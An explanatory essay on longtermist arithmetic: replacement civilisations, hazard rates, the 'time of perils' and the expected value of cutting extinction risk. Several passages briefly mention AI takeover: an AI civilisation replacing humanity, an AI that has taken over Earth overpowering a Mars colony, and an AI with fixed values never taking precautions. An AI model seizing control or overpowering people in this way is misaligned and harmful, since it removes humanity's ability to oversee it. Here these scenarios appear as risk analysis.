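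The real uncertainties are much wider, above all about how often life begins. Life's early appearance on Earth is weak evidence that it begins easily, again because of the selection effect. Sandberg and colleagues model the rate at which life begins with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. Before accounting for astronomical observations, they find a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

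The absence of visible aliens raises these figures to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. The low ends are based only on the failure to find signals from nearby stars. The high ends are based on the apparent lack of settlement in our part of the galaxy, which is stronger evidence if interstellar settlement is feasible.

These are probabilities that nobody else exists now, but a replacement could also arise later. This makes little difference at the median estimate of the settlement-based calculation, which is about $10^{-34}$ civilisations per galaxy. With so few expected per galaxy, the whole observable universe would be very unlikely to produce one even over billions of years. The accessible universe is smaller still, because the expansion of space puts the most distant galaxies out of reach. So there is a substantial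 chance that nobody will ever replace us if we disappear and the Earth produces no successor.

#### Civilisations that have not reached us yet

Hanson and colleagues reach a very different result. They start from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared early in the history of the universe. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last roughly 2,000 times as long. If advanced life needs several hard steps to evolve, nearly all of it should appear much later than today, on planets that have far more time for those steps.

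One proposed explanation for why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history is that some civilisations are "grabby". These civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent others like ours from arising there. Once they fill the universe, there is no empty space left for a civilisation like ours to arise in, so any that does must appear before then.

The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the timing of events in Earth's history. They estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by treating today as a typical date for one to begin. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we don't see any of these civilisations. If the frontiers move at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after they become visible, so few observers have time to notice them.

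In the resulting model, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If they arrived at random with an average wait in that range, the yearly rate of arrival would be between $5 \times 10^{-10}$ and $5 \times 10^{-9}$. But arrival in this model is closer to a fixed date than a random event, because the frontier is already moving towards us.

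How much weight this deserves depends largely on whether the date at which humanity appeared needs explaining. We may not be early at all if nearly all planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, perhaps because of stellar flares. We are also not clearly early if Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps. And one can reject the assumption that humanity's date is typical. Sandberg and colleagues' result needs none of these assumptions, but it rests on their own judgement of how wide the uncertainties are.

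Both calculations also rely on the sky looking empty. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges this by suggesting that machines may be able to spread between the stars while leaving only faint traces. If so, seeing no alien frontier is weaker evidence that none is approaching. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar possibility and suggest that astronomers look for long circular arcs where the edges of alien territory cross the sky.

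#### A ceiling on the rate of replacement

As a working judgement, Tarsney puts the combined rate of replacement, from Earth and elsewhere, at no more than about $10^{-6}$ per year, but he does not derive this figure. He knows of no research that tightly constrains the chance of another civilisation evolving on Earth, and he notes that plausible estimates for the universe as a whole span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

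This figure is best read as an upper limit on the rate. It would mean that a replacement takes a million years to appear on average, which is much less than the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees and hundreds of times less than the wait in the grabby aliens model. The true rate may well be a thousand times lower, or so low that no replacement ever appears.

### What replacement does to the argument

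A replacement civilisation would limit how much is lost if we go extinct. Until it arrives, the loss each year is the whole value our civilisation would have had that year. After that, the yearly loss is only the difference in value between our civilisation and the new one.

Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 100 million years, with each year worth 1 unit. If nothing replaces humanity, extinction now would mean a loss of 100 million units. If an equally valuable civilisation arises after 10 million years and lasts until the same end date, the loss is only 10 million. If the new civilisation is half as valuable, 10 million units are lost before it arises and 45 million afterwards, for a total of 55 million. If it is sufficiently more valuable than humanity, extinction could increase total value.

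An AI civilisation that takes over from us replaces us immediately. The loss in this example is 50 million units if that civilisation is half as valuable as ours would have been, and the full 100 million if it is worth nothing. A worthless AI civilisation could be worse than an ordinary extinction, because machines that control the Earth might prevent the evolution of another intelligent species that could have reduced the loss to 10 million.

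The decay formula gives the effect of replacements on an action that raises our chance of survival by one percentage point, if the replacements arrive at random and are as valuable as we are. The table assumes that a surviving civilisation has a hazard rate of $10^{-8}$ per year, and so lasts 100 million years on average.

| Rate of replacement (per year) | Average wait | Chance of a replacement within a billion years | Expected extra years of civilisation |
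|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 million years | practically certain | 9,900 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 100 million years | practically certain | 500,000 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 1 billion years | 63% | 909,000 |
| $10^{-11}$ | 100 billion years | 1% | 999,000 |

At Tarsney's ceiling, replacement removes about 99 per cent of the action's value. At $10^{-9}$, within the range suggested by the grabby aliens model, it removes only about 9 per cent, because we would probably have died out before the replacement arrived.

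The formula assumes that the difference we made ends when a replacement arrives. This assumption suits a successor on Earth better than a civilisation arriving from space. If our descendants had spread through many galaxies before meeting another civilisation, the two might fight or settle on a peaceful border. Hanson and colleagues leave both possibilities open. With a peaceful border, our survival would still determine who occupies the galaxies on our side. The loss from our extinction would then be the value of our use of those galaxies minus the value of theirs, for as long as the border would have held.

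### Collapse

A collapse of civilisation differs from extinction because it leaves people who can rebuild. A catastrophe that killed 99.9 per cent of humanity would leave about eight million survivors, probably more people than were alive at any one time before farming began. Since people invented farming several times independently, survivors could probably invent it again.

The first farmers lived roughly 12,000 years ago. If survivors lost everything and took 10,000 years on average to rebuild, $b$ would be $10^{-4}$ per year, at least a hundred times Tarsney's ceiling for replacement after extinction. For a civilisation that would otherwise last a million years on average, lowering the risk of collapse by one percentage point would then add about 99 expected years of civilisation. The same cut in extinction risk added about 9,100 years in the earlier example, where a replacement took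 ten million years on average.

Some collapses may still turn into extinctions. The survivors could be too scattered to maintain a population, or a second disaster could strike while they were weak. If one collapse in a hundred ended this way, preventing that risk would add about 91 expected years, nearly as much as avoiding the long delay in all the others.

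## How stable survival is

Human extinction may be permanent, but a civilisation that survives one danger still faces others. Its expected lifespan depends on its hazard rate and, above all, on whether that rate falls.

### If the hazard rate never falls

Suppose the hazard rate per century is a constant $r$. The chance of surviving $n$ more centuries is $(1-r)^n$, and the average remaining lifetime is about $1/r$ centuries. A civilisation that faces a 1 per cent risk per century lasts about 10,000 years on average. It has a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long, but its chance of lasting a million years is about 2 in 10<sup>44</sup>.

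The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses this arithmetic to object to longtermism, and Richard Chappell discusses the objection in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022). Schwitzgebel suspects that most generations with technology as powerful as ours will face a risk of perhaps 1 per cent per century or more. If he is right, humanity will almost certainly not survive for a million years.

A constant hazard rate makes extinction certain eventually, because $(1-r)^n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, however small $r$ is. The same is true if the rate falls for a while and then levels off above zero. But if it levels off at one in a million per century, the average lifetime is 100 million years.

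### What it would take to last for ever

A civilisation has a chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard rate falls fast enough that the hazards of all future periods add up to a finite total.

Suppose the risk is 1/4 in the first century, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving the first century is 3/4. The chance of surviving the first two is 3/4 × 8/9, or 2/3. For three centuries it is 5/8, and for four it is 3/5. After $n$ centuries it is

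$$\frac{n+2}{2(n+1)}$$

which gets ever closer to one half but never drops below it. This civilisation has an even chance of lasting for ever.

If the risks of extinction in successive centuries are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving one century is 1/2, the chance of surviving two is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of surviving $n$ is $1/(n+1)$. This approaches zero as $n$ grows, so eventual extinction is certain even though the risk falls every century.

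The hazards in the first series add up to about 0.64, however many centuries we include. Those in the second grow without limit, though very slowly: the first million of them add up to only about 13. In general, if the hazards add up to $H$, the chance of survival is $e^{-H}$, which is above zero only when $H$ is finite. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), states the condition in this form. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a small example: a hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. (The formula treats danger as continuous, so it gives 52 per cent instead of 50 for the first series.)

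Physics rules out literal eternity, since the Earth will become uninhabitable and even the longest-lived stars will eventually burn out.

In practice, survival therefore depends on the sum of the hazards up to whichever limit applies. If the limit is a million centuries, a civilisation with the first series of risks survives for about 500,000 centuries on average, and one with the second series for about 13. Survival can also last a long time if the hazard is constant but low enough. At one in ten million per century, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

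### Natural risks

The best evidence about these rates concerns natural dangers, such as asteroids, volcanic eruptions and diseases. Adding up the known dangers would miss any that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid this problem by using only how long humans have already survived.

If the yearly hazard rate is $\mu$, the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, a species would have only about one chance in a million of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 it would have one chance in ten, which makes that rate doubtful but does not exclude it. A longer record gives tighter bounds:

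| Record of survival | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of such a record | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row treats the whole genus as one lineage, although several of its species died out along the way.

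Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check these bounds against other evidence. The highest estimate they cite for typical mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives an average species lifespan of about 560,000 years. Species in the human family lasted a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once in 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions are the one exception, because by one estimate they happen every 17,000 years. But humans survived the biggest eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

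#### Could survivors be misled by their own survival?

An observer selection effect could also distort this evidence, because a species that dies out before it develops science cannot study its own past. If science takes a very long time to develop, any species that has it will see a long history of its own survival, even if most species like it die out early.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this by adding a step that a species must complete before it can study its own past. They find that the distortion is usually small. Suppose that the step takes a million years on average, but extinction occurs every 1,000 years on average. Very few species complete the step, and those that do take only about 1,000 years on average, so they look back on a short history. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. When the step happens by chance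 at a constant rate, the correction never raises the bounds by more than a factor of two, however slow the step is.

The method fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, say 200,000 years, because every scientist would then look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, whatever the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because cultural development involves a good deal of chance. Some African communities were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

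If natural dangers were the only ones, survival would be fairly stable. Even if the extinction risk were 1 in 87,000 per year, humanity would survive 87,000 years on average, and the record of the whole genus suggests an average closer to a million.

### Man-made risks

These bounds cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Our ancestors' survival provides no evidence about nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which they never faced. We learn very little from applying the same method to the roughly 80 years since the first atomic bombs. Even if the risk of extinction were 3 per cent a year, which adds up to about 95 per cent over a century, humanity would have had about one chance in ten of surviving this long.

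Modern conditions can also make natural dangers worse. Air travel spreads diseases, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Humanity's past survival still provides some evidence about these risks. Anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year must also think modern life has made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous.

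Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that man-made risks already exceed the bounds they calculated. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times even the loosest bound. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, and Ord says in *The Precipice Revisited* that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction.

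#### Ord's estimate and what it would mean if it never fell

Estimates of man-made risk are personal judgements, since there is no past record from which to calculate it. The best known, in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), is that the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years is about one in six. As AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) explains, this includes the chance of a dystopia from which humanity could never recover, so it is higher than his estimate for extinction alone.

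Ord attributes most of the risk to artificial intelligence, which he puts at one in ten. He estimates the risk from engineered pandemics and from unforeseen man-made dangers at about 3 per cent each, from climate change at one in a thousand, and from all natural causes together at one in ten thousand. On these figures, natural dangers make up less than a thousandth of the total.

Ord's later review gives no new estimate of total risk. He thinks the risk from climate change has fallen, partly because the world is no longer on course for the worst emissions and partly because scientists now consider extreme warming less likely for a given amount of carbon. He thinks nuclear risk has risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For pandemics and AI, he reports some changes that raise the risk and others that lower it.

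If a risk of one in six per century never fell, civilisation would survive five more centuries on average. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 16 per cent, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million.

This may be too pessimistic for human-originating civilisation, since an AI that killed everyone might carry on a civilisation of its own. But even without the risk from AI, the other risks on Ord's list would still come to about 7 per cent per century, giving an average survival time of 12 or 13 centuries. With figures close to his, survival lasts a very long time only if the risk later falls a great deal.

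### The time of perils

Many people who think the present risk is high expect this. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a pattern that might repeat on many planets. A species discovers science, quickly gains the power to destroy itself, and then either learns to control that power or dies out. If it learns, it leaves the "time of perils" behind.

Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that the dangerous period must be short and the risk afterwards very low. The table shows why, using Ord's one-in-six risk for each dangerous century.

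| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of getting through it | Average future if risk then falls to 1% per century | Average future if risk then falls to 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 69% | 7,000 years | 690,000 years |
| 5 centuries | 40% | 4,300 years | 400,000 years |
| 10 centuries | 16% | 2,000 years | 160,000 years |
| 50 centuries | 0.01% | 500 years | 610 years |

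Even if extinction risk fell to 1 per cent per century, civilisation would last only a few thousand years on average. For it to last hundreds of thousands of years on average, the risk would have to fall more than a thousandfold within a few centuries.

People usually believe that extinction risk is high now because technology has become so destructive. Thorstad thinks the same reasoning implies that risk should rise rather than fall, because future technology will be more powerful still.

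*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) goes further and argues that general intelligence inevitably produces threats to the species that has it. The paper contrasts humans with horseshoe crabs, which have lasted 450 million years without endangering themselves. This comparison is weak, since horseshoe crabs are a famous example because they survived. More than 99 per cent of all species have died out, nearly all from causes other than advanced intelligence. We also know of only one technological species, which is too few to show what usually happens to them.

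Past experience doesn't settle whether extinction risk will rise or fall. If Ord's figures are right, it rose more than a thousandfold within a few generations, so very large changes are possible. Whether it will fall by as much depends on what could cause such a fall.

#### Settling space

A disaster on one planet might spare people on another. Suppose each settlement has a 10 per cent chance of destruction in any century, and disasters strike settlements independently. A single settlement would last ten centuries on average. If there are ten settlements, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is one in ten billion.

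If settlers also keep founding new settlements and replacing lost ones, so that the number doubles every century, the chance of losing them all falls from 0.1 to 0.01, then to 0.0001, then to 0.00000001. These hazards have a finite sum, and civilisation has an 89 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. Expansion into space could therefore make hazards fall as fast as the condition requires.

All of this depends on the settlements' risks being independent. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand risk per century of an event that destroys every settlement at once, the average lifetime cannot exceed 100,000 years, no matter how many settlements there are.

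Thorstad objects that the dangers that worry people most would not be independent from one planet to another. Asteroids and volcanoes are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession, but they account for almost none of Ord's estimate of total risk. An AI that had taken over the Earth could probably overpower a small colony on Mars, and people who could infect everyone on Earth might well infect the colonists too. He also cites critics who think settling space would increase the danger, for instance by leading to wars.

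Thorstad allows that great distances could help. Nothing travels faster than light, so people in other star systems might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading towards them. Chappell gives spreading out among the stars as one of two ways humanity might become safe, since some people should then escape any given threat.

Thorstad expects space settlement to take many millennia, but at Ord's level of risk, the chance of surviving even 2,000 years is less than 3 per cent. Settlement could make an already fairly safe civilisation much safer, but it would probably come too late to end the dangerous period.

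#### Growing wealth and spending on safety

Economists have observed that pollution sometimes rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. People with plenty to consume gain less from consuming a little more and have more to lose, so they become willing to pay for a cleaner environment. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that extinction risk could follow the same curve.

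In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, $A$ stands for the level of technology, which sets the most that society could consume. Society actually consumes a fraction $x$ of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Better technology raises the risk, and sacrifice lowers it. The model assumes that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, which means that society could reduce the risk by keeping its consumption fixed and putting all further growth into safety.

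A planner then chooses $x$ at each moment to best balance consumption and safety. While society is poor, the planner sacrifices nothing, and the risk rises as technology advances. Later the planner gives up a growing share of what society could consume, and the risk falls. This happens even if the planner cares much less about later generations than about the present one.

Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on a number, $\gamma$, that measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that there are three possible outcomes:

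- If $\gamma$ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially. Its sum is finite, so civilisation has a chance of surviving for ever.
- If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, like the series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. Catastrophe is certain.
- If $\gamma$ is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero, and catastrophe is again certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from economic research. In a simulation with a present risk of 0.1 per cent per year, the risk peaks around the middle of this century, and the chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe is about 65 per cent. The risk then declines slowly. In the long run it falls by about 0.4 per cent of its current level each year, so it would take nearly 2,000 years to fall from its peak to one in a million per year. The result is an illustration, since they chose several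 of the numbers to give a clear picture.

The model also implies that halting technological progress would not prevent extinction, because a society that stopped would keep its current hazard rate forever, and any constant rate above zero eventually leads to extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

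Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's earlier model one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has three objections. The first is that risk in that model comes from consumption, whereas the dangers people fear most, such as rogue AI and bioterrorism, come from technology. In the 2024 model the hazard depends directly on technology, which largely resolves this objection, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model withstands his criticism.

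His second objection is that safety technology can be dangerous. Technology that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks developing it now would be a bad idea. In the model, this amounts to doubting that $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$. There is little evidence either way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard from AI.

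How stable survival is also depends on the source of the risk. That paper distinguishes the danger of having a powerful AI model in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one. Richer societies can pass quickly through a dangerous stage of technology, which reduces the first kind of danger. But if each new invention carries its own risk, reaching it sooner doesn't reduce that risk. Survival then lasts only if the risk per invention falls or the inventions stop.

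Thorstad's last objection is that real societies have no such planner. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer others to pay for it, and politicians seldom look beyond the next election. Recent work supports him. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that a lack of coordination could keep risk from falling. It adds that an AI whose values became fixed before anyone recognised the danger of further growth might never take precautions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk depends not only on technology but also on market structure and institutions, which affect how developers trade safety against speed. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who expect extinction have a reason to consume now instead of saving, which weakens their incentive to prevent it.

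In the model, wealth could make a careful society safe even if technology keeps getting more dangerous, but this doesn't establish that our own society will be careful enough.

#### Wiser institutions

Sagan and Ord think that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has not yet acquired virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. These would be virtues of civilisation as a whole, so humanity could become more patient through better institutions even if individual people did not.

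Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by so much so soon. He considers the example of unity under one government. If the government of a country with 5 per cent of the world's people came to represent everyone, it would protect 20 times as many people and would have about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. For India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the factor would be less than seven. Both increases are far smaller than the thousandfold fall in risk that a long future requires.

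This calculation probably underestimates how much unity could reduce the risk. It covers only how much a government would care about the risk, but a united world would also have no arms races, which are a major source of danger.

Thorstad's point about patience is harder to answer. Some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations or convened citizens' assemblies, and he accepts that such reforms help. But he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

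The record since 2020 is mixed. Ord had expected an obvious, immediate danger to unite people, but during the Covid pandemic the unity lasted only a few months. The British and American governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. On climate change, policy has helped to steer the world away from the worst emissions. Institutions can evidently reduce a particular risk over several decades, but they have so far achieved nothing close to a thousandfold reduction in all risks.

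#### Advanced AI

The remaining argument is that AI, the technology Ord fears most, could also end the danger. An AI that reliably did what people wanted might detect new diseases early, enforce arms treaties and stop anyone from building a hostile AI. Chappell's second way to safety is to give such an AI almost unlimited power to watch people and prevent them from doing serious harm. This would work quickly, unlike settling space, and could deal with every kind of man-made risk.

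Thorstad leaves this argument aside, saying that it raises too many questions about AI for one paper, so his case against the time of perils is incomplete. He called the hypothesis "probably false" in the abstract of Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, but in his later paper he says only that it is not well supported.

Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* breaks the AI argument down into 18 premises and lists many ways it could fail. AI might make people richer without making them safer. It might advance other dangerous technologies, such as bioengineering, faster than anyone could control them. Or humanity might get through this dangerous period and then enter another. Rethink Priorities thinks it is reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability, and suggests that anyone who relies on it must be willing to act on chances below 1 per cent.

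The number of premises is a poor guide to how stable survival is, although a long list does make a conclusion less likely. If 18 independent premises each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be about 2 per cent. But Rethink Priorities itself says that some of the premises may not be necessary. Others are moral claims, or claims about how good the future would be, which have no bearing on how long civilisation lasts. Several explain why AI is dangerous now, and if those are false, the present risk is lower than Ord thinks and survival is more stable.

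The important premises here are that an AI could control the other risks, that people would use it to do so, and that it would keep controlling them. The last may be the hardest to believe, because the protection would have to continue for hundreds of thousands of years.

Chappell thinks that any substantial chance of reaching safety is enough to make the expected future enormous, even if humanity is unlikely to reach it. In reply, Schwitzgebel concedes that a probability of about 1 per cent might be reasonable, though he later says he is still wavering. A 1 per cent chance of reaching a risk of one in ten thousand per century would add about 10,000 years to civilisation's expected lifetime. That is 20 times its expected lifetime if the risk stayed at Ord's one in six per century.

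## What one reduction in extinction risk is worth

### Multiplying by the number of future lives

The usual way to value a small cut in extinction risk is to multiply it by the number of future lives that extinction would prevent. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figure for that number is 10<sup>14</sup>, the lives that another million years on Earth would bring. If an action lowers near-term extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>), its expected value is 10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup>, or a million lives.

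They also try 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> lives, which give some weight to futures where humanity settles space or creates conscious digital minds. A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system with people would be enough to give an expected 10<sup>18</sup> lives.

Greaves and MacAskill's best-documented example is NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which looks for asteroids that might hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked more than 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across. They assume that the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would lower this chance by a twentieth. On these assumptions, the survey reduced extinction risk by about one in three billion in total, or 5 × 10<sup>-16</sup> for every $100.

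They compare this with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000. That is 0.025 lives per $100, ignoring any long-term effects. The table shows the expected number of lives $100 would save under each estimate of the size of the future.

| Use of $100 | 10<sup>14</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> future lives | 10<sup>24</sup> future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey up to 2012 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
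| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health care against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, the survey did about twice as much good per dollar as bednets, but finishing the search would do about 800 times less. The AI row is the least certain. It assumes a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates.

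All these figures depend on how long survival lasts. A future of 10<sup>14</sup> lives, with ten billion in each century, lasts 10,000 centuries. So the calculation assumes that a world saved from extinction now will last a million years on average, which requires a later extinction risk of about one in 10,000 per century. If the risk were 1 per cent per century, a saved world would last only about 100 centuries, and the million lives would fall to 10,000. At 20 per cent per century, it would last five centuries, and the million lives would fall to 500. At that risk, the Spaceguard Survey would have saved 0.000025 lives per $100, a thousandth of what bednets save.

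The larger estimates also depend heavily on unlikely futures. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 1 per cent chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years would multiply their cautious estimate by 100. That 1 per cent chance would then account for about 99 per cent of all expected lives.

*The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018, cited in later works as Adamczewski) gives another reason to distrust the simple product. That product is the value of humanity's full potential multiplied by the chance of reaching it, which depends on every danger humanity will ever face. It is easy to include only this century's risk, which amounts to assuming that nothing can go wrong afterwards.

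### A constant risk in every century

Ord set out a better model in an unpublished note. Sittler developed it further, and Thorstad uses it in *High risk, low reward*.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth $v$, that the risk of extinction in each century is $r$, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving $i$ centuries is $(1-r)^i$, so the expected value of the future, including this century, is

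$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20 per cent per century this is $4v$, and at 0.1 per cent it is $999v$.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and has no effect on later risks. The chance of getting through the century rises by $f \times r$. A world that gets through has the value of this century, $v$, plus an expected future of $v(1-r)/r$, which together make $v/r$. The action's expected value is therefore

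$$f r \times \frac{v}{r} = f v$$

The risk has dropped out. The table shows this for an action that halves the risk this century.

| Risk per century | Reduction in risk | Value of getting through this century | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 percentage points | 5 centuries | half a century |
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 50 centuries | half a century |
| 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points | 500 centuries | half a century |

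Halving the extinction risk in one century is worth exactly the same whether the risk is high or low, though most people would expect it to be worth far more when the risk is high. Halving a higher risk saves more worlds, but each of them lasts a correspondingly shorter time because it faces the same higher risk in every later century. Ord concludes that there is "no sweet spot between these extremes".

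The two-state model gives the same result. In that model, an action is worth $p/(a+b)$ in extra survival time. Here $p$ is $fr$, the hazard rate $a$ is $r$, and $b$ is zero because extinction is permanent, so the action is worth $f$ extra centuries of survival.

Even eliminating this century's extinction risk would be worth only one extra century. Thorstad adds that cutting the risk by one trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

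Even a small fraction of a century's value can still be large. Suppose a programme costing $250 billion reduced total extinction risk this century by 1 per cent of its current level. If a century contains ten billion lives, the reduction is worth 100 million lives, at $2,500 per life. The programme would be slightly better value than bednets, but nowhere near the millions of times better that the largest estimates of the future imply.

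Most of the value of the reduction in risk would still come after this century. At a risk of 20 per cent, a fifth of the gain comes from this century, and at 1 per cent a hundredth does. So an action can do most of its good after this century without doing an astronomical amount of good.

The cancellation depends on measuring the reduction as a fraction of the existing risk. If we measure it in percentage points instead, an action is worth more when the risk is low. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005 centuries at a risk of 20 per cent, but 0.5 centuries at 0.2 per cent. Sittler prefers fractions because he expects percentage points to become harder to remove as fewer remain, much as a safe car is harder to improve than a dangerous one. That is plausible as a general rule, but a particular danger could be easy to remove even when the total risk is low.

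### A danger that ends

The result changes completely if the risk is high now but will soon fall. Suppose the risk is $r$ per century for $N$ centuries, starting with this one, and then drops to $s$ for ever. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of surviving the century by $fr$, as before. To benefit from the safe period, a saved world must then survive the remaining $N-1$ dangerous centuries, which has probability $(1-r)^{N-1}$. The safe period is worth $v(1-s)/s$, so the total gain is

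$$f r (1-r)^{N-1} \times \frac{v(1-s)}{s} \;+\; f v\left[1-(1-r)^N\right]$$

The second part is the extra value during the dangerous period itself. It never exceeds $fv$.

With $r = 0.2$ and $s = 0.0001$, the risk falls from one in five per century to one in 10,000, and the safe period is worth about 10,000 centuries. If the danger ends after this century, the gain is $0.2 \times 10{,}000 = 2{,}000$ times $fv$. If it lasts 20 centuries, a world saved now has only a 1.4 per cent chance of surviving the other 19, and the gain drops to about $30fv$. The table gives the gain as a multiple of $fv$ for other cases, all with a 20 per cent risk per century during the dangerous period.

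| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 9 | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 83 | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 820 | 270 | 30 | 1 |

Thorstad explains the effect of a long dangerous period with the example of someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person is practically certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

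When the dangerous period is much longer than a century, a lower risk during it makes a saved world more likely to reach safety but leaves less risk for the action to remove. The benefit from the safe period is therefore greatest at an intermediate risk, $1/N$ per century. For a danger that lasts 20 centuries, that is 5 per cent, and the gain is then about $190fv$ instead of $30fv$. If the danger lasts only this century, the gain rises with the risk. People who think extinction risk is very high can therefore consistently think that reducing it is extremely valuable, provided they expect the danger to be brief.

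Even a small chance that the risk will fall greatly makes the expected gain much larger, and Chappell made a similar argument about the length of the future. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk will fall to one in 10,000 after this century, and it otherwise stays at 20 per cent for ever, the expected gain is $(0.01 \times 2{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1)fv$, or about $21fv$.

### Centuries that grow in value

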